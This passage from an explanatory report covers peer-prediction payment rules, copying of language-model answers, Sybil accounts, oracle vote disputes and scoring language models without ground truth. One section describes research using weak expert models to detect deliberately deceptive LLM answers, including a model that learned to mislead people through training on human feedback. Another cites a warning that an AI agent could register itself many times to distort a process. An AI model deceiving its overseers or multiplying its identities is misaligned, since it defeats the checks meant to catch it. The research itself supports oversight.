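When the buyer sampled the same model as at least one of the copiers, two people were more informative about each other than two copiers were in every case but one, across all four tasks and all 25 pairings of models. The exception was GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons, where its answers predicted people's answers better than experts' answers predicted one another's. Some of the other margins were small. For toxic comments with GPT-3.5, two people scored 0.167 and two copiers scored 0.161.

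### Does conditioning help to catch copiers?

To test detection, Zhang and colleagues used the same mixtures of real workers and simulated cheaters as in their test of plain CA, with up to 20% of the workers copying a model. The buyer's sample was a separate answer from the same model the copiers used. The table reports the *AUC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives results for a method that fits the Dawid-Skene model and ranks workers by their estimated accuracy.

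| Copiers use | Plain CA, three comment tasks | Conditioned CA, three comment tasks | Plain CA, comparisons | Conditioned CA, comparisons | Dawid-Skene, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72–0.90 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Mistral | 0.72–0.79 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemma | 0.71–0.78 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
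| Phi | 0.67–0.76 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The largest gain for GPT-4 copiers was on the chatbot comparisons, where the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.85. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, it rose from 0.43 or less to about 0.77. GPT-4's answers to these comparisons looked like an unusually good worker's to any method that didn't take into account what GPT-4 would say. When the copiers used one of the other four models for the comparisons, the Dawid-Skene method did as well as conditioned CA or better, probably because those models' answers differed more from people's and were easier to spot as outliers. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their method is the most reliable when the buyer doesn't know who is in the crowd.

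Conditioned CA greatly improved detection in the one case where the weak assumption failed, probably because copiers were never more than a fifth of the simulated crowd. Most of a copier's peers gave human answers, and GPT-4's answers carried little information about those once the buyer had conditioned on another GPT-4 answer. If most workers had copied GPT-4, most of a copier's peers would have been other copiers, and the failed assumption suggests that copiers would have outscored honest workers.

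Conditioning doesn't require the buyer to sample the model's answer to every task. When 15% of workers copied the model, having it answer half of the questions was enough to beat plain CA in every case except hateful comments with GPT-3.5 copiers. Where the model's answers differed clearly from people's, a fifth of the questions was sometimes enough.

These results are the best evidence available for the method, but all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the smaller ones were weak even then. The simulated cheaters copied every answer without changes, while real workers who use a model may edit its answers or ask it only about the hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the supposedly honest workers may also have been cheating when the labels were collected.

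They also tried the idea on open-ended text, using human reviews of 500 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and reviews written by the five models. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 scores of −1, 0 or 1 for features such as novelty and experimental design. The buyer then removed the part of each review's scores that pointed in the same direction as the scores of a model-written review of the same paper, and compared what was left. This method caught simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly, but it has no theoretical guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues see much room for improvement.

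### When the buyer doesn't know which model people use

A buyer has to guess which model the copiers use, and if the guess is slightly off, copiers can earn more than honest reporters. Suppose all copiers get the same answer from a model that is right 70% of the time, and the buyer's sample matches that answer on 90% of tasks. The copiers then earn 0.18 from each other, and honest reporters earn 0.162. For honest pairs to earn more, the buyer's sample has to match the copiers' answer on more than about 91% of tasks. In the prediction-market study described earlier, two different models gave the same yes/no answer on 86% to 91% of questions, so sampling a similar model may not be enough.

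Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling every model that copiers might use, scoring each worker against each model, and paying according to the lowest score. Someone who copies one of these models will do badly on at least one score, while an honest worker should do reasonably well on all of them. In their test, each copier chose one of two models at random, and the buyer sampled both. The method was again the most reliable of those they compared, but they didn't test it with copiers who used a model the buyer hadn't considered. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also lowers honest workers' scores, and probably hurts those with few tasks the most.

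Conditioning removes only the shortcuts that the buyer has thought of and can sample, and no list of models covers them all. Two reporters who answer according to whether the task description has an even number of letters still earn 0.50 from each other under conditioned CA, because the model's answer doesn't explain their agreement. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge the same weakness in their method, giving the example of people who agree to report the third letter of the third word.

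### Honest use of AI help

Some reporters use a model to do better work, and it isn't obvious how conditioned CA treats them. Suppose the 80% reporters know the answer to 60% of tasks and flip a coin on the rest. If one of them asks the 70% model instead of flipping a coin, that reporter's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%.

Under plain CA, two reporters who do this earn 0.356 from each other, about twice what they earned without help. Under conditioned CA, with the copiers' exact answer as the sample, they earn 0.151, the same as before. They get no credit for the extra accuracy, which came from the model, and no penalty for using it. This seems right if the buyer can combine the model's answers with the reports, since the buyer already has everything the model contributed.

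Such a payment rule seems less fair to a reporter who checks each of the model's answers and usually finds nothing wrong. If they never find a mistake, their reports are identical to a copier's and they earn zero, although their checking may be what the buyer wanted. Zhang and colleagues leave distinguishing harmful copying from productive collaboration to future work. A rule based only on final answers can't make that distinction for a reporter who always agrees with the model.

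### What is left when the model is as good as people

As models improve, they leave less for people to add. In the running example, when the buyer has the exact answer, an honest pair earns 0.72 × m(1 − m) for a model of accuracy m:

| Model's accuracy | Honest pay under conditioned CA |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.151 |
| 80% | 0.115 |
| 90% | 0.065 |
| 95% | 0.034 |
| 99% | 0.007 |

With a 95% model, the buyer has to multiply the payments by more than five to reward honest work as much as plain CA does, and the noise in the scores grows in proportion. At some point it would be cheaper to use the model's answers alone, or to ask people only about the tasks where the model is least reliable.

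The problem is worse when the model is more accurate than the reporters. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Suppose the model is always right, and two reporters are right on 80% of tasks but share a misconception that makes both wrong on the other 20%. Once the buyer conditions on the model's answer, the only correlation left between the reporters comes from the misconception. Conditioned CA pays them 0.32, while a reporter who is always right earns nothing.

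The method therefore suits tasks where human judgement is the standard, such as judging which of two answers people prefer or whether a comment offends them. On these tasks the buyer wants to learn any view that people share and the model lacks, even if the model would classify it as an error. On factual questions the buyer would first need to know that people can still correct the model, and paying them for agreement can't establish that.

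## What happens when one party reports under many identities?

Conditioned CA removes agreement that comes from a model the buyer can sample. It can't remove agreement between *Sybil identities*, which are several accounts that one party controls, because that party can make them agree on anything, including a careful answer that no model would give. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organisations, traces this attack to a 2002 paper by Douceur and warns that an AI agent could register itself many times and distort any process that uses the number of agents as a signal.

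Peer prediction treats matching reports from two accounts as evidence that both reporters looked at the task. It also draws each account's peer from the other accounts, so a party with several accounts is sometimes its own peer.

### One answer from ten accounts

Suppose one party owns 10 of 100 accounts and, like everyone else, is right 80% of the time. It works out one answer per task and sends it from all ten accounts. Each of these accounts earns 0.50 when its peer is one of the nine others with the same owner, just as copies of one model do, and 0.18 when its peer is one of the remaining 90. The average over all 99 possible peers is (9 × 0.50 + 90 × 0.18) / 99, or about 0.209.

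Each of the party's ten identities earns about 0.21 per task, slightly more than an honest reporter's 0.18. Together they earn 2.09 per task for one piece of work, 11.6 times what an honest reporter earns for the same effort.

The party could also skip the work and have its accounts answer by a rule based on the task's wording. The accounts would then earn 0.50 from each other and nothing from honest peers. This earns more than honest work once more than 36% of their pairings are with each other, which takes 37 accounts in a crowd of 100.

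| Accounts the party owns, out of 100 | One honest answer, pay per account | One honest answer, total pay | Wording rule, pay per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.209 | 2.09 | 0.045 |
| 37 | 0.296 | 10.97 | 0.182 |
| 50 | 0.338 | 16.92 | 0.247 |

A party with many accounts has a stronger reason to do the work once than a reporter with one account. With ten accounts, an honest answer earns 1.64 more per task than the wording rule, compared with 0.18 more with one account. This harms the buyer, who pays for and counts the same answer many times. If three of the five reports on a task come from one party, that party decides the majority vote, which is then right 80% of the time instead of 94%.

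How a party uses its accounts depends on its goal. A lazy duplicator wants to sell one piece of work several times. A coordinated ring, which may have one owner or many, looks for the combination of reports that pays the most. An adversary wants the buyer to accept a false answer and may be willing to lose money. Protection against one often doesn't work against the others.

### Why duplicates are hard to price

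Theorists call a rule *false-name-proof*, or *Sybil-proof*, if nobody can gain by using extra identities. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) describes this as a refinement of truthfulness for open and anonymous settings such as the internet. A party's gain is judged by the total its identities receive, as in *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (2013), which studies rewards for passing on a question until someone answers it. Sybil-proofness implies ordinary truthfulness because an attacker with no extra identities is just a single participant, as *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (2022) points out.

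*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) turns the idea into a condition on auction prices. Buying a set of items through several identities must never cost less than buying it through one. For a buyer of reports, the equivalent condition is that several accounts sending the same answer must never receive more in total than one account would. CA fails this test badly, and so does any rule that pays each account separately for matching honest peers.

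Dividing a fixed sum per task among the accounts that answer it doesn't deter multiple identities, because a party with ten accounts gets ten shares. If the buyer instead paid each account only for what its report adds to all the others, each of ten identical reports would add nothing to the other nine. But in a large crowd, the other reports nearly determine the true answer, so an honest report would also add almost nothing. A party with two accounts could still earn money, because each account's report would help predict the other's mistakes.

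Extra accounts are much less useful when each payment requires separate work. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) studies a network whose members earn a private currency by doing work for one another. A party's accounts together must do as much work as a single account would to earn the same amount, and new accounts start with no money. In peer prediction, the same would be true if two accounts with one owner never got the same task.

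### Rings that choose their reports together

*Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) studies customers who review a product or service. Each customer is either satisfied or not, and the payment for a review depends on how many of the other reviews are positive. The designer knows how often good and bad providers satisfy their customers. In the paper's example, 80% of plumbers are good and satisfy 90% of customers, while the rest satisfy 15%. When each review is compared with one other, paying $1.54 for a matching positive review and $2.62 for a matching negative one means that an honest review earns at least $1 more on average than a lie.

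They prove that if all reviewers can coordinate before they hire the plumber, honesty is never the only equilibrium. If reviewers can compare experiences before they report, no rule makes honesty strictly best, because a reviewer who already knows the other reports faces the same payments whether she was satisfied or not.

Stronger results are possible when some reviewers outside the ring are honest. If the ring's members can't share money, payments can make honesty each member's best choice whatever the other members do, but only if the ring contains at most half of the reviewers. In 5,000 randomly generated settings, the cost of such payments rose steeply once the ring exceeded a third of the reviewers.

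Accounts owned by one party can share money, so Jurca and Faltings handle them differently. They require only that the party's total pay is highest when its accounts together file the correct number of positive reviews. They show in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009) that one honest review from outside the party is enough in principle, but the payments become very large. If a party owns three of the six accounts reviewing the plumber, some payments are as high as 46, and if it owns five, one is 5,569.

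These payments are also designed for accounts that each have their own experience of the plumber, but a lazy duplicator has only one experience to report. Under the payments for three of six accounts, a customer who hired the plumber once and was satisfied would expect 9.49 for filing two positive reviews and one negative, but 9.05 for filing three positive ones. A dissatisfied customer would do best with two negative reviews and one positive. So the payments would encourage a lazy duplicator to file at least one false review.

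Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, calculate how large a ring must be before its members gain by lying. They use a version of the original 2005 method, in which each answer implies a forecast of what other people saw. The rule scores that forecast against every other report and pays the average score. In their example, each of 100 reporters sees a "high" or "low" signal, and two-thirds of signals are high. Someone who sees high expects another reporter to see high with probability 0.8, and someone who sees low expects another to see low with probability 0.6.

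With the Brier score, honest reporters average 0.627, while 40 people who agree to always say "high" average 0.682. Rings of up to 27 can't gain from any plan they make in advance, but rings of 28 or more gain by always saying "high". If people join only when they would gain no matter what they see, the limit rises from 27 to 44, because members who see low lose more when the rule compares them with honest reporters. With the logarithmic score, the limit of 27 becomes 28.

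The limits assume that members don't tell one another what they saw. Han and colleagues point out that if members do, honesty can fail even for rings whose size stays constant as the crowd grows. Someone who owns 27 accounts sees every signal those accounts receive, so the limit of 27 doesn't apply to Sybil identities.

### Adversaries who want a false answer

Suppose an adversary knows the true answers and always reports the opposite. Under CA, an honest reporter in the running example expects a score of −0.30 when paired with one of the adversary's accounts and 0.18 when paired with an honest peer. The reporter's overall expected score is therefore positive as long as the adversary controls fewer than 37.5% of their peers. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020), which uses CA to pay for trained classifiers, proves a general limit of this kind, and its formula also gives 37.5% here.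 The limit rises to 50% if the honest reporters are as accurate as possible.

The buyer's answers become less accurate long before honest work stops paying. If the adversary owns 20% of a large pool of accounts and five random accounts answer each task, the majority is right about 75% of the time instead of 94%. The adversary loses an average of 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14 per report, if the buyer can collect negative payments. CA pays the adversary's accounts for false reports, on average, once they have each other as peers more than 37.5% of the time.

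Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, study crowds in which some reporters respond to payments and the rest are adversaries who may coordinate in any way after seeing all of their signals. Their simpler rule pays each reporter a version of the mutual information between their reports and a random peer's. In the running example, this is 0.18 for an honest pair. If adversaries make up a fraction α of the crowd and there are enough tasks, no strategy beats honesty by more than about 4α. The theorem therefore guarantees that honest reports pay more than reports that ignore the signal only if 4α is below 0.18, which means adversaries make up less than 4.5% of the crowd.

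Their other rule treats the tasks that a reporter shares with each peer as a separate batch, then uses a learning algorithm to find the pattern common to most batches even if adversaries have corrupted a few. The error shrinks toward zero as the number of tasks grows, but all reporters must have the same signal distribution, and the proof covers only adversaries who make up less than 1/900 of the crowd, which is at most one account in a crowd of 1,000. This limit comes from the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm would raise it. The guarantees also cover only payments to non-adversarial reporters, and Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing adversaries to future work.

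### What the defences cost

According to *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), it is effectively impossible to stop one party from having several accounts unless something, such as a credit card, ties each account to a real-world identity. Without such a link, a designer can only make extra accounts more expensive or less useful.

**Random, hidden assignment** makes extra accounts less useful. If the buyer gives each task to five random accounts out of 100, a party with ten accounts gets about 42% of the tasks and files an average of 1.2 reports on each. It then earns about 0.25 for each answer it works out, instead of 2.09. Random assignment also limits adversaries. If accounts can choose their tasks, three of them can control any task that gets five reports, but with random assignment, a party with ten accounts has a majority on only 0.7% of tasks. Hiding who the peers are adds little, because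 a party's accounts can send the same answer whoever their peers are. The drawback of random assignment is that reporters can't choose the tasks they know most about, and two people rarely share many tasks, so the buyer can't learn a separate Delta matrix for each pair.

**Account fees** don't work if every account gets the same tasks. A duplicate earns at least as much as an honest reporter's account and takes no effort to run, so a fee high enough to deter duplicates would drive out honest reporters first.

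**Deposits** can work better because only people the buyer accuses of cheating lose them. In the ten-account example, a duplicate account earns 20.9 over 100 tasks. If the buyer catches it 20% of the time and keeps both the pay and the deposit, the deposit must be more than about 84 to make duplication unprofitable. An honest reporter would have to put up the same 84 to earn 18. If the buyer wrongly accused 2% of honest reporters, honest reporters would lose an average of about 2 each, or 11% of their pay.

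**Proof of identity** stops a single person from opening ten accounts, but it takes away reporters' anonymity and excludes anyone without the right documents. It does not stop a ring of real people from colluding, or people from selling access to their verified accounts. Identity checks on AI agents can also fail because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes, an attacker can compromise other parties' agents, whose identities are all genuine.

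Caps on tasks or pay per account make the problem worse, since opening another account becomes the only way to earn more. The buyer needs proof of identity to apply these caps to each person instead. A cap on the number of reports per task doesn't require proof of identity, and it limits how often a party can sell the same answer.

**Detecting similar answers** is the usual approach in crowdsourcing. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes attackers who send the same random answers from several accounts, which can lead a platform to reject careful workers who disagree with them. It cites a method that clusters accounts and, in experiments, detected multiple attackers accurately and at low cost while the work was under way.

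Exact duplicates are easy to find. Two honest reporters in the running example agree on 68% of tasks, so the chance that they agree on 30 in a row is about 1 in 100,000. A buyer who flags pairs that agree on all 30 would rarely accuse an honest pair, even though a crowd of 100 has 4,950 pairs.

A party can avoid this by having each account flip 20% of its answers at random. Any two of its accounts then agree on 68% of tasks, the same rate as two honest reporters. The flips lower each account's accuracy to 68% and its average pay to about 0.115, but ten accounts still earn 1.15 for one piece of work, more than six times an honest reporter's pay. The buyer could still notice that the accounts agree more than their accuracy explains, since independent reporters who are right 68% of the time would agree on only 56% of tasks. Detecting the difference would take a few hundred shared tasks per pair,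 and accounts with different owners who consult the same model would look just as suspicious.

### Votes weighted by stake

Blockchain oracles, which supply programs on a blockchain with facts about the outside world, avoid the duplication problem by counting money instead of accounts. The prediction market Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA to settle its bets. Anyone can challenge a proposed outcome, and a challenge can lead to a vote in which holders of UMA's tokens have votes in proportion to their tokens. Someone with 1,000 tokens has the same number of votes whether they keep them in one wallet or spread them over ten, whereas a system that paid per account would pay the ten wallets ten times.

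Weighting by stake protects against extra accounts, but not against a party with a lot of money. A 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Mint republished as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. Because one person can own several wallets, the true concentration may be higher. The investigation also linked at least 60% of the past year's active voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five.

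UMA fines people who vote with the minority, which it says pushes voters toward the correct outcome. This is a form of output agreement, so a voter who expects most others to choose a wrong answer does better by choosing it too. The fine deters a dishonest voter only if it is larger than what they would win on the bet, and a voter who expects to be in the majority doesn't expect a fine.

Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes a dispute over a market on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026. The market had more than $60 million in trading volume. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and 31 but did not disclose the sale until June 1. Supporters of "yes" pointed to the sale date, while Polymarket said nothing had confirmed the sale before the deadline. Traders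 challenged two proposals to settle the market as "no", which sent the question to a token vote. The price of "yes" fell below one cent while the vote was still open. The article also reports that in March 2025, a single party used 25% of the votes to settle a $7 million market in a questionable way.

In the same month as the Bitcoin vote, Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that a much larger market required. In both cases, people disagreed about what the question meant, so a voter had little private information to report and a strong reason to guess how the largest holders would interpret it.

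A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that the foundation had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a UMA vote.

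## What happens when language models are scored by peer prediction?

Besides setting people's pay, peer prediction can rank language models' answers, or reward the models during training, when nobody can check whether the answers are correct. Developers often use another model as the judge, but a strong model can write a false answer that convinces a weak judge. Peer prediction doesn't depend on whether an answer looks right. However, its guarantees are about people who want money, and they may not carry over to models, especially models that never receive the payment.

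### How much one answer helps to predict another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, in which one reporter predicts another. The reporters are language models that answer the same question, and each takes a turn as the source and as the target. The expert is a separate model, which can be much weaker. The source earns whatever its answer adds to the expert's prediction of the target's answer. If A_s and A_t are the two answers and P_j is the probability that expert j assigns, the source's score is

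$$S_s = \sum_t \sum_j \big[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\big].$$

In the running example, with an expert who knows the reporters' accuracy, the source earns 0.096 bits on average, the same as in Kong and Schoenebeck's common ground mechanism. But the expert estimates the relation between the answers directly, so nobody has to assume conditional independence.

The expert earns the same logarithmic scores as in the original mechanism. The target earns nothing as a target, but it also serves as a source and isn't told which role an answer will have.

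The expert reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions without seeing each other's work. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The program calculates the probability that the expert would write Bob's exact answer next, then repeats this with a prompt that leaves Alice out. Because the answers contain long reasoning, the reasoning affects these probabilities much more than the final answer does.

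Scoring whole texts can also reward shared phrasing. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, uses a language model to predict one human review from another. To limit this problem, a model first rewrites every review in a standard style, and one version of the scoring rule rewards a review only for what it adds to a prediction that already uses the reviewed paper's abstract. On reviews from the conference ICLR, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's, and the version that used the abstract penalised the models' reviews more than the version without it. Qiu and colleagues' baseline includes three of the target's earlier answers, so it accounts for some of the target's style but not for the content that any model would write about the new question.

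### The two theorems

The first theorem shows that honest answers and honest probabilities are an equilibrium if all reporters and experts share correct beliefs about how the reporters' answers relate. If a source misreports, the expert bases its prediction on the wrong signal, which can't improve the prediction on average. In the running example, a source that reverses every answer while the expert expects honesty loses 0.30 bits per question.

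The theorem also states that no equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. The proof uses the data-processing inequality to show this for the reporters, but it isn't true for the experts. If every reporter always gave the same answer, an expert would predict it perfectly and score zero, the highest possible score. With the honest reporters from the running example, an expert scores about −1.9 bits per prediction pair. The factor of three in Schoenebeck and Yu's original rule avoids a related problem by making honesty maximise everyone's total score. Qiu and colleagues dropped it to make the scores more stable. This matters little in their experiments because they don't train their experts.

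Their second theorem drops the shared picture. Each reporter and each expert has its own prior, drawn independently from one population of priors. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by lying, with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of reporters n and the number of experts m both satisfy

$$m, n \ \ge\ \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right).$$

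I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L₀ limits how far two priors can differ on the probability of an answer, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. A lie that exploits one expert's peculiar beliefs no longer raises the liar's score when the score averages over many experts.

The condition requires many reporters and experts even when priors differ only mildly. If answers are as informative as in the running example and priors differ by a factor of at most 1.2, honest answers score 0.066 in natural units, so ε must be smaller than that to be meaningful. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 800 reporters and 800 experts. The proof refers to a term with ε² in place of ε, which would require many more.

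Qiu and colleagues' main experiments used a handful of reporters and often one expert. The theorem also assumes that the experts' priors come from the same population as the reporters', which is hard to believe when a 0.135-billion-parameter model scores 8-billion-parameter models. Clones of one model aren't independent draws, either. The theorem gives a reason to use a large and varied pool, but the experimental results have to be judged without its support.

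### Training a model on the score

In the training experiment, the reporters were four clones of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth the size of each reporter. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. Qiu and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-form ones and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

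In one experiment, a Llama model was fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. The reporters' answers to each question were then ranked by peer-prediction score, and the model was trained on 120,000 pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge's ratings recovered less, whether the judge was the same 0.135B model or Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times larger.

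The result is impressive for such a small expert, but the setup helped. Three of the four clones were honest, so an answer close to Llama's usual one would usually help to predict the others. The score could therefore restore Llama's usual answers, including its mistakes. An undamaged Llama barely changed when Qiu and colleagues trained it on the score.

### Ranking models of different sizes

To test whether better answers score higher, Qiu and colleagues compared Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using Mistral-7B as the expert. The larger models tended to score higher across the 85 subjects. A model's average score in a subject correlated at 0.50 with its accuracy there. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

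The score was much less reliable for single answers. Another test used three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B as reporters, and the table shows how the scores correlated with whether each answer was correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model acting as judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

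Qiu and colleagues point out that the correlation between a continuous score and a yes/no outcome is always low, even for a good score. So 0.19 may be better than it looks, but this can't explain the negative correlation with the 7B expert, where wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. Larger judges did better, and above 0.5B the judge was a better guide to correctness than the peer prediction score.

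### Detecting deliberate deception

To test their main claim, which is about deception, Qiu and colleagues gave the same model honest and deceptive instructions and measured how well each answer's score predicted which instructions had produced it. The reporters had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Peer prediction got better at separating honest from deceptive answers as the reporters grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when the reporters were more than 100 times larger than the expert. A judge's ratings were worse than random guesses when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

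They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. Testimony changes little for a capable juror, who can work out the answer alone, but a weak juror relies on it, so honest testimony is more useful and false testimony more damaging.

This explanation goes beyond the theorems, and in one respect conflicts with them. For an expert with a consistent picture of the reporters,

$$\log\frac{P(A_t\mid A_s)}{P(A_t)}=\log\frac{P(A_s\mid A_t)}{P(A_s)},$$

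so the honest answer predicts the deceptive one exactly as well as the reverse. With only two reporters, and no answer serving as its own target, the ideal expert of the first theorem would always give both the same score. But in tests with one honest and one deceptive reporter, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, and on more than half in nearly every pairing. The difference must come from the expert's imperfections. This may well be a useful regularity in how weak models use strong models' answers, but game theory doesn't guarantee it, and nothing ensures that it will persist in models trained to exploit it.

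In the same tests, a larger gap wasn't always better. The best expert for Qwen2.5-1.5B reporters was the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

### When most of the reporters deceive

Qiu and colleagues considered the possibility that the score simply measures resemblance to an honest majority. They varied the number of deceptive clones among four Llama-3.1-8B reporters:

| Deceptive reporters | Expert with 7B parameters | Expert with 0.36B parameters |
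|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | honest answers score higher | honest answers score higher |
| 2 of 4 | deceptive answers score higher | honest answers score higher |
| 3 of 4 | deceptive answers score higher | mixed |

With the 7B expert, the score followed the majority, and at an even split it favoured deception. The tiny expert did better. If any one reporter switched from honesty to deception while the others kept their answers, its score fell on average, even when three of the four were deceptive.

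Two other checks addressed the same concern. One used honest and deceptive versions of Mistral 7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 9B as reporters, so the honest answers didn't all come from one model. The other used a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive. In both, the score still worked better when the gap between reporter and expert was larger.

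These results are good evidence that a small expert can penalise deliberate lies without an honest majority of clones. They don't show how the score handles shared errors, because no experiment varied how often honest reporters make the same mistake. The deceptive models were set up to give false answers deliberately, and the test labelled every other answer honest, even if it was mistaken. Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers share many mistakes, so mixing three model families doesn't make honest errors independent. If all the honest reporters share a misconception, each one's answer helps the expert predict the others, and the score rises.

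A peer prediction evaluation on about 37,000 questions with two 8B reporters and a 7B expert takes 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge of the same size rating one 8B model. Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees against collusion to future work.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

*Bayesian Truth Serum* (Drazen Prelec, 2004) asks each reporter for an answer and an estimate of how common every answer will be among the others. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), an answer that 50% of people choose is surprisingly common if they predicted 25% on average, and surprisingly uncommon if they predicted 75%.

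Let x̄_k be the share of reporters who give answer k, and ȳ_k the geometric mean of their predictions for that share. A reporter who gives answer k and predicts the shares y earns

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\alpha\sum_i \bar{x}_i\log\frac{y_i}{\bar{x}_i},$$

where the positive weight α determines how much the prediction counts. The first term is the *information score*. The second is the *prediction score*, which is highest, at zero, when the prediction is exactly right.

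Honest reporting has a higher expected score because a person's own signal changes what they expect others to see. In the running example, suppose the true answer is yes and there are many reporters, so 80% say yes. Those who saw yes predict 68%, and those who saw no predict 32%, so the geometric mean of the predictions is about 58%. "Yes" is more common than predicted and scores +0.45 bits, while "no" scores −0.90. A reporter who sees yes doesn't know the truth, but expects to score +0.18 bits by saying yes and −0.63 by saying no.

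*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* explains that an answer and a prediction together reveal the common prior, so the buyer doesn't need to know it. But the rule needs many reporters because it compares predictions with observed frequencies.

Prelec and colleagues later turned the idea into a way to choose an answer. The *surprisingly popular* rule picks the answer whose actual share exceeds its predicted share by the most. Lu and colleagues mention the usual example, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a big city. Suppose 65% say yes and expect 90% to agree, while the 35% who know the right answer expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is then 83%. "No" gets 35% instead of the predicted 17%, so the rule correctly chooses it.

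### Why the rule doesn't help panels of models

This rule could correct a shared misconception if some reporters know better and also know that most others don't. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested whether it helps when the voters are language models. They estimated from many questions how each model usually answers when another gives a particular answer, rather than asking the models for predictions.

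Ai and colleagues prove that the true answer's average lead over the alternatives is no larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under a majority vote. With three reporters from the running example, the lead is 0.90 votes under majority voting and 0.58 under the surprisingly popular rule, although both choose the same winner every time. They explain that the rule corrects systematic bias in a crowd, and capable models have less of this bias than people do. Another reason is that they shuffle the answer options and estimate the predictions across all questions, so the predictions can't show that a particular question is misleading, which is the information the Philadelphia example depends on. They propose an "inverse" rule that uses the same correlations to favour the true answer more strongly, and report that their methods consistently beat majority voting on standard benchmarks and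 a maternal health dataset.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, presented at ICML 2026, Shuo Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items and predict one another's judgments. Every variant of Bayesian Truth Serum, including the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. The difference was statistically significant, and results on another 150 questions from general benchmarks followed the same pattern.

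The variants improved calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Their calibration error was 21% to 32% lower than the majority vote's. Liu's explanation is that the method pulls extreme confidence toward the middle, which tones down overconfident answers but also loses some correct ones. Liu also withdrew a claim that the panel beats its best individual member, because the hardest questions were too easy to test it. Liu now recommends using the method to estimate confidence rather than to replace voting.

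Liu blames the failure mainly on shared pretraining, which makes the models' errors dependent. The models also aren't strategic, and the confidence they state is sampled text, not a coherent belief. Shared pretraining is a plausible cause but may not be the only one. Ai and colleagues assume conditional independence and still prove that the surprisingly popular rule has no advantage, so the rule might not have helped these panels even if their errors had been independent.

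### Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward

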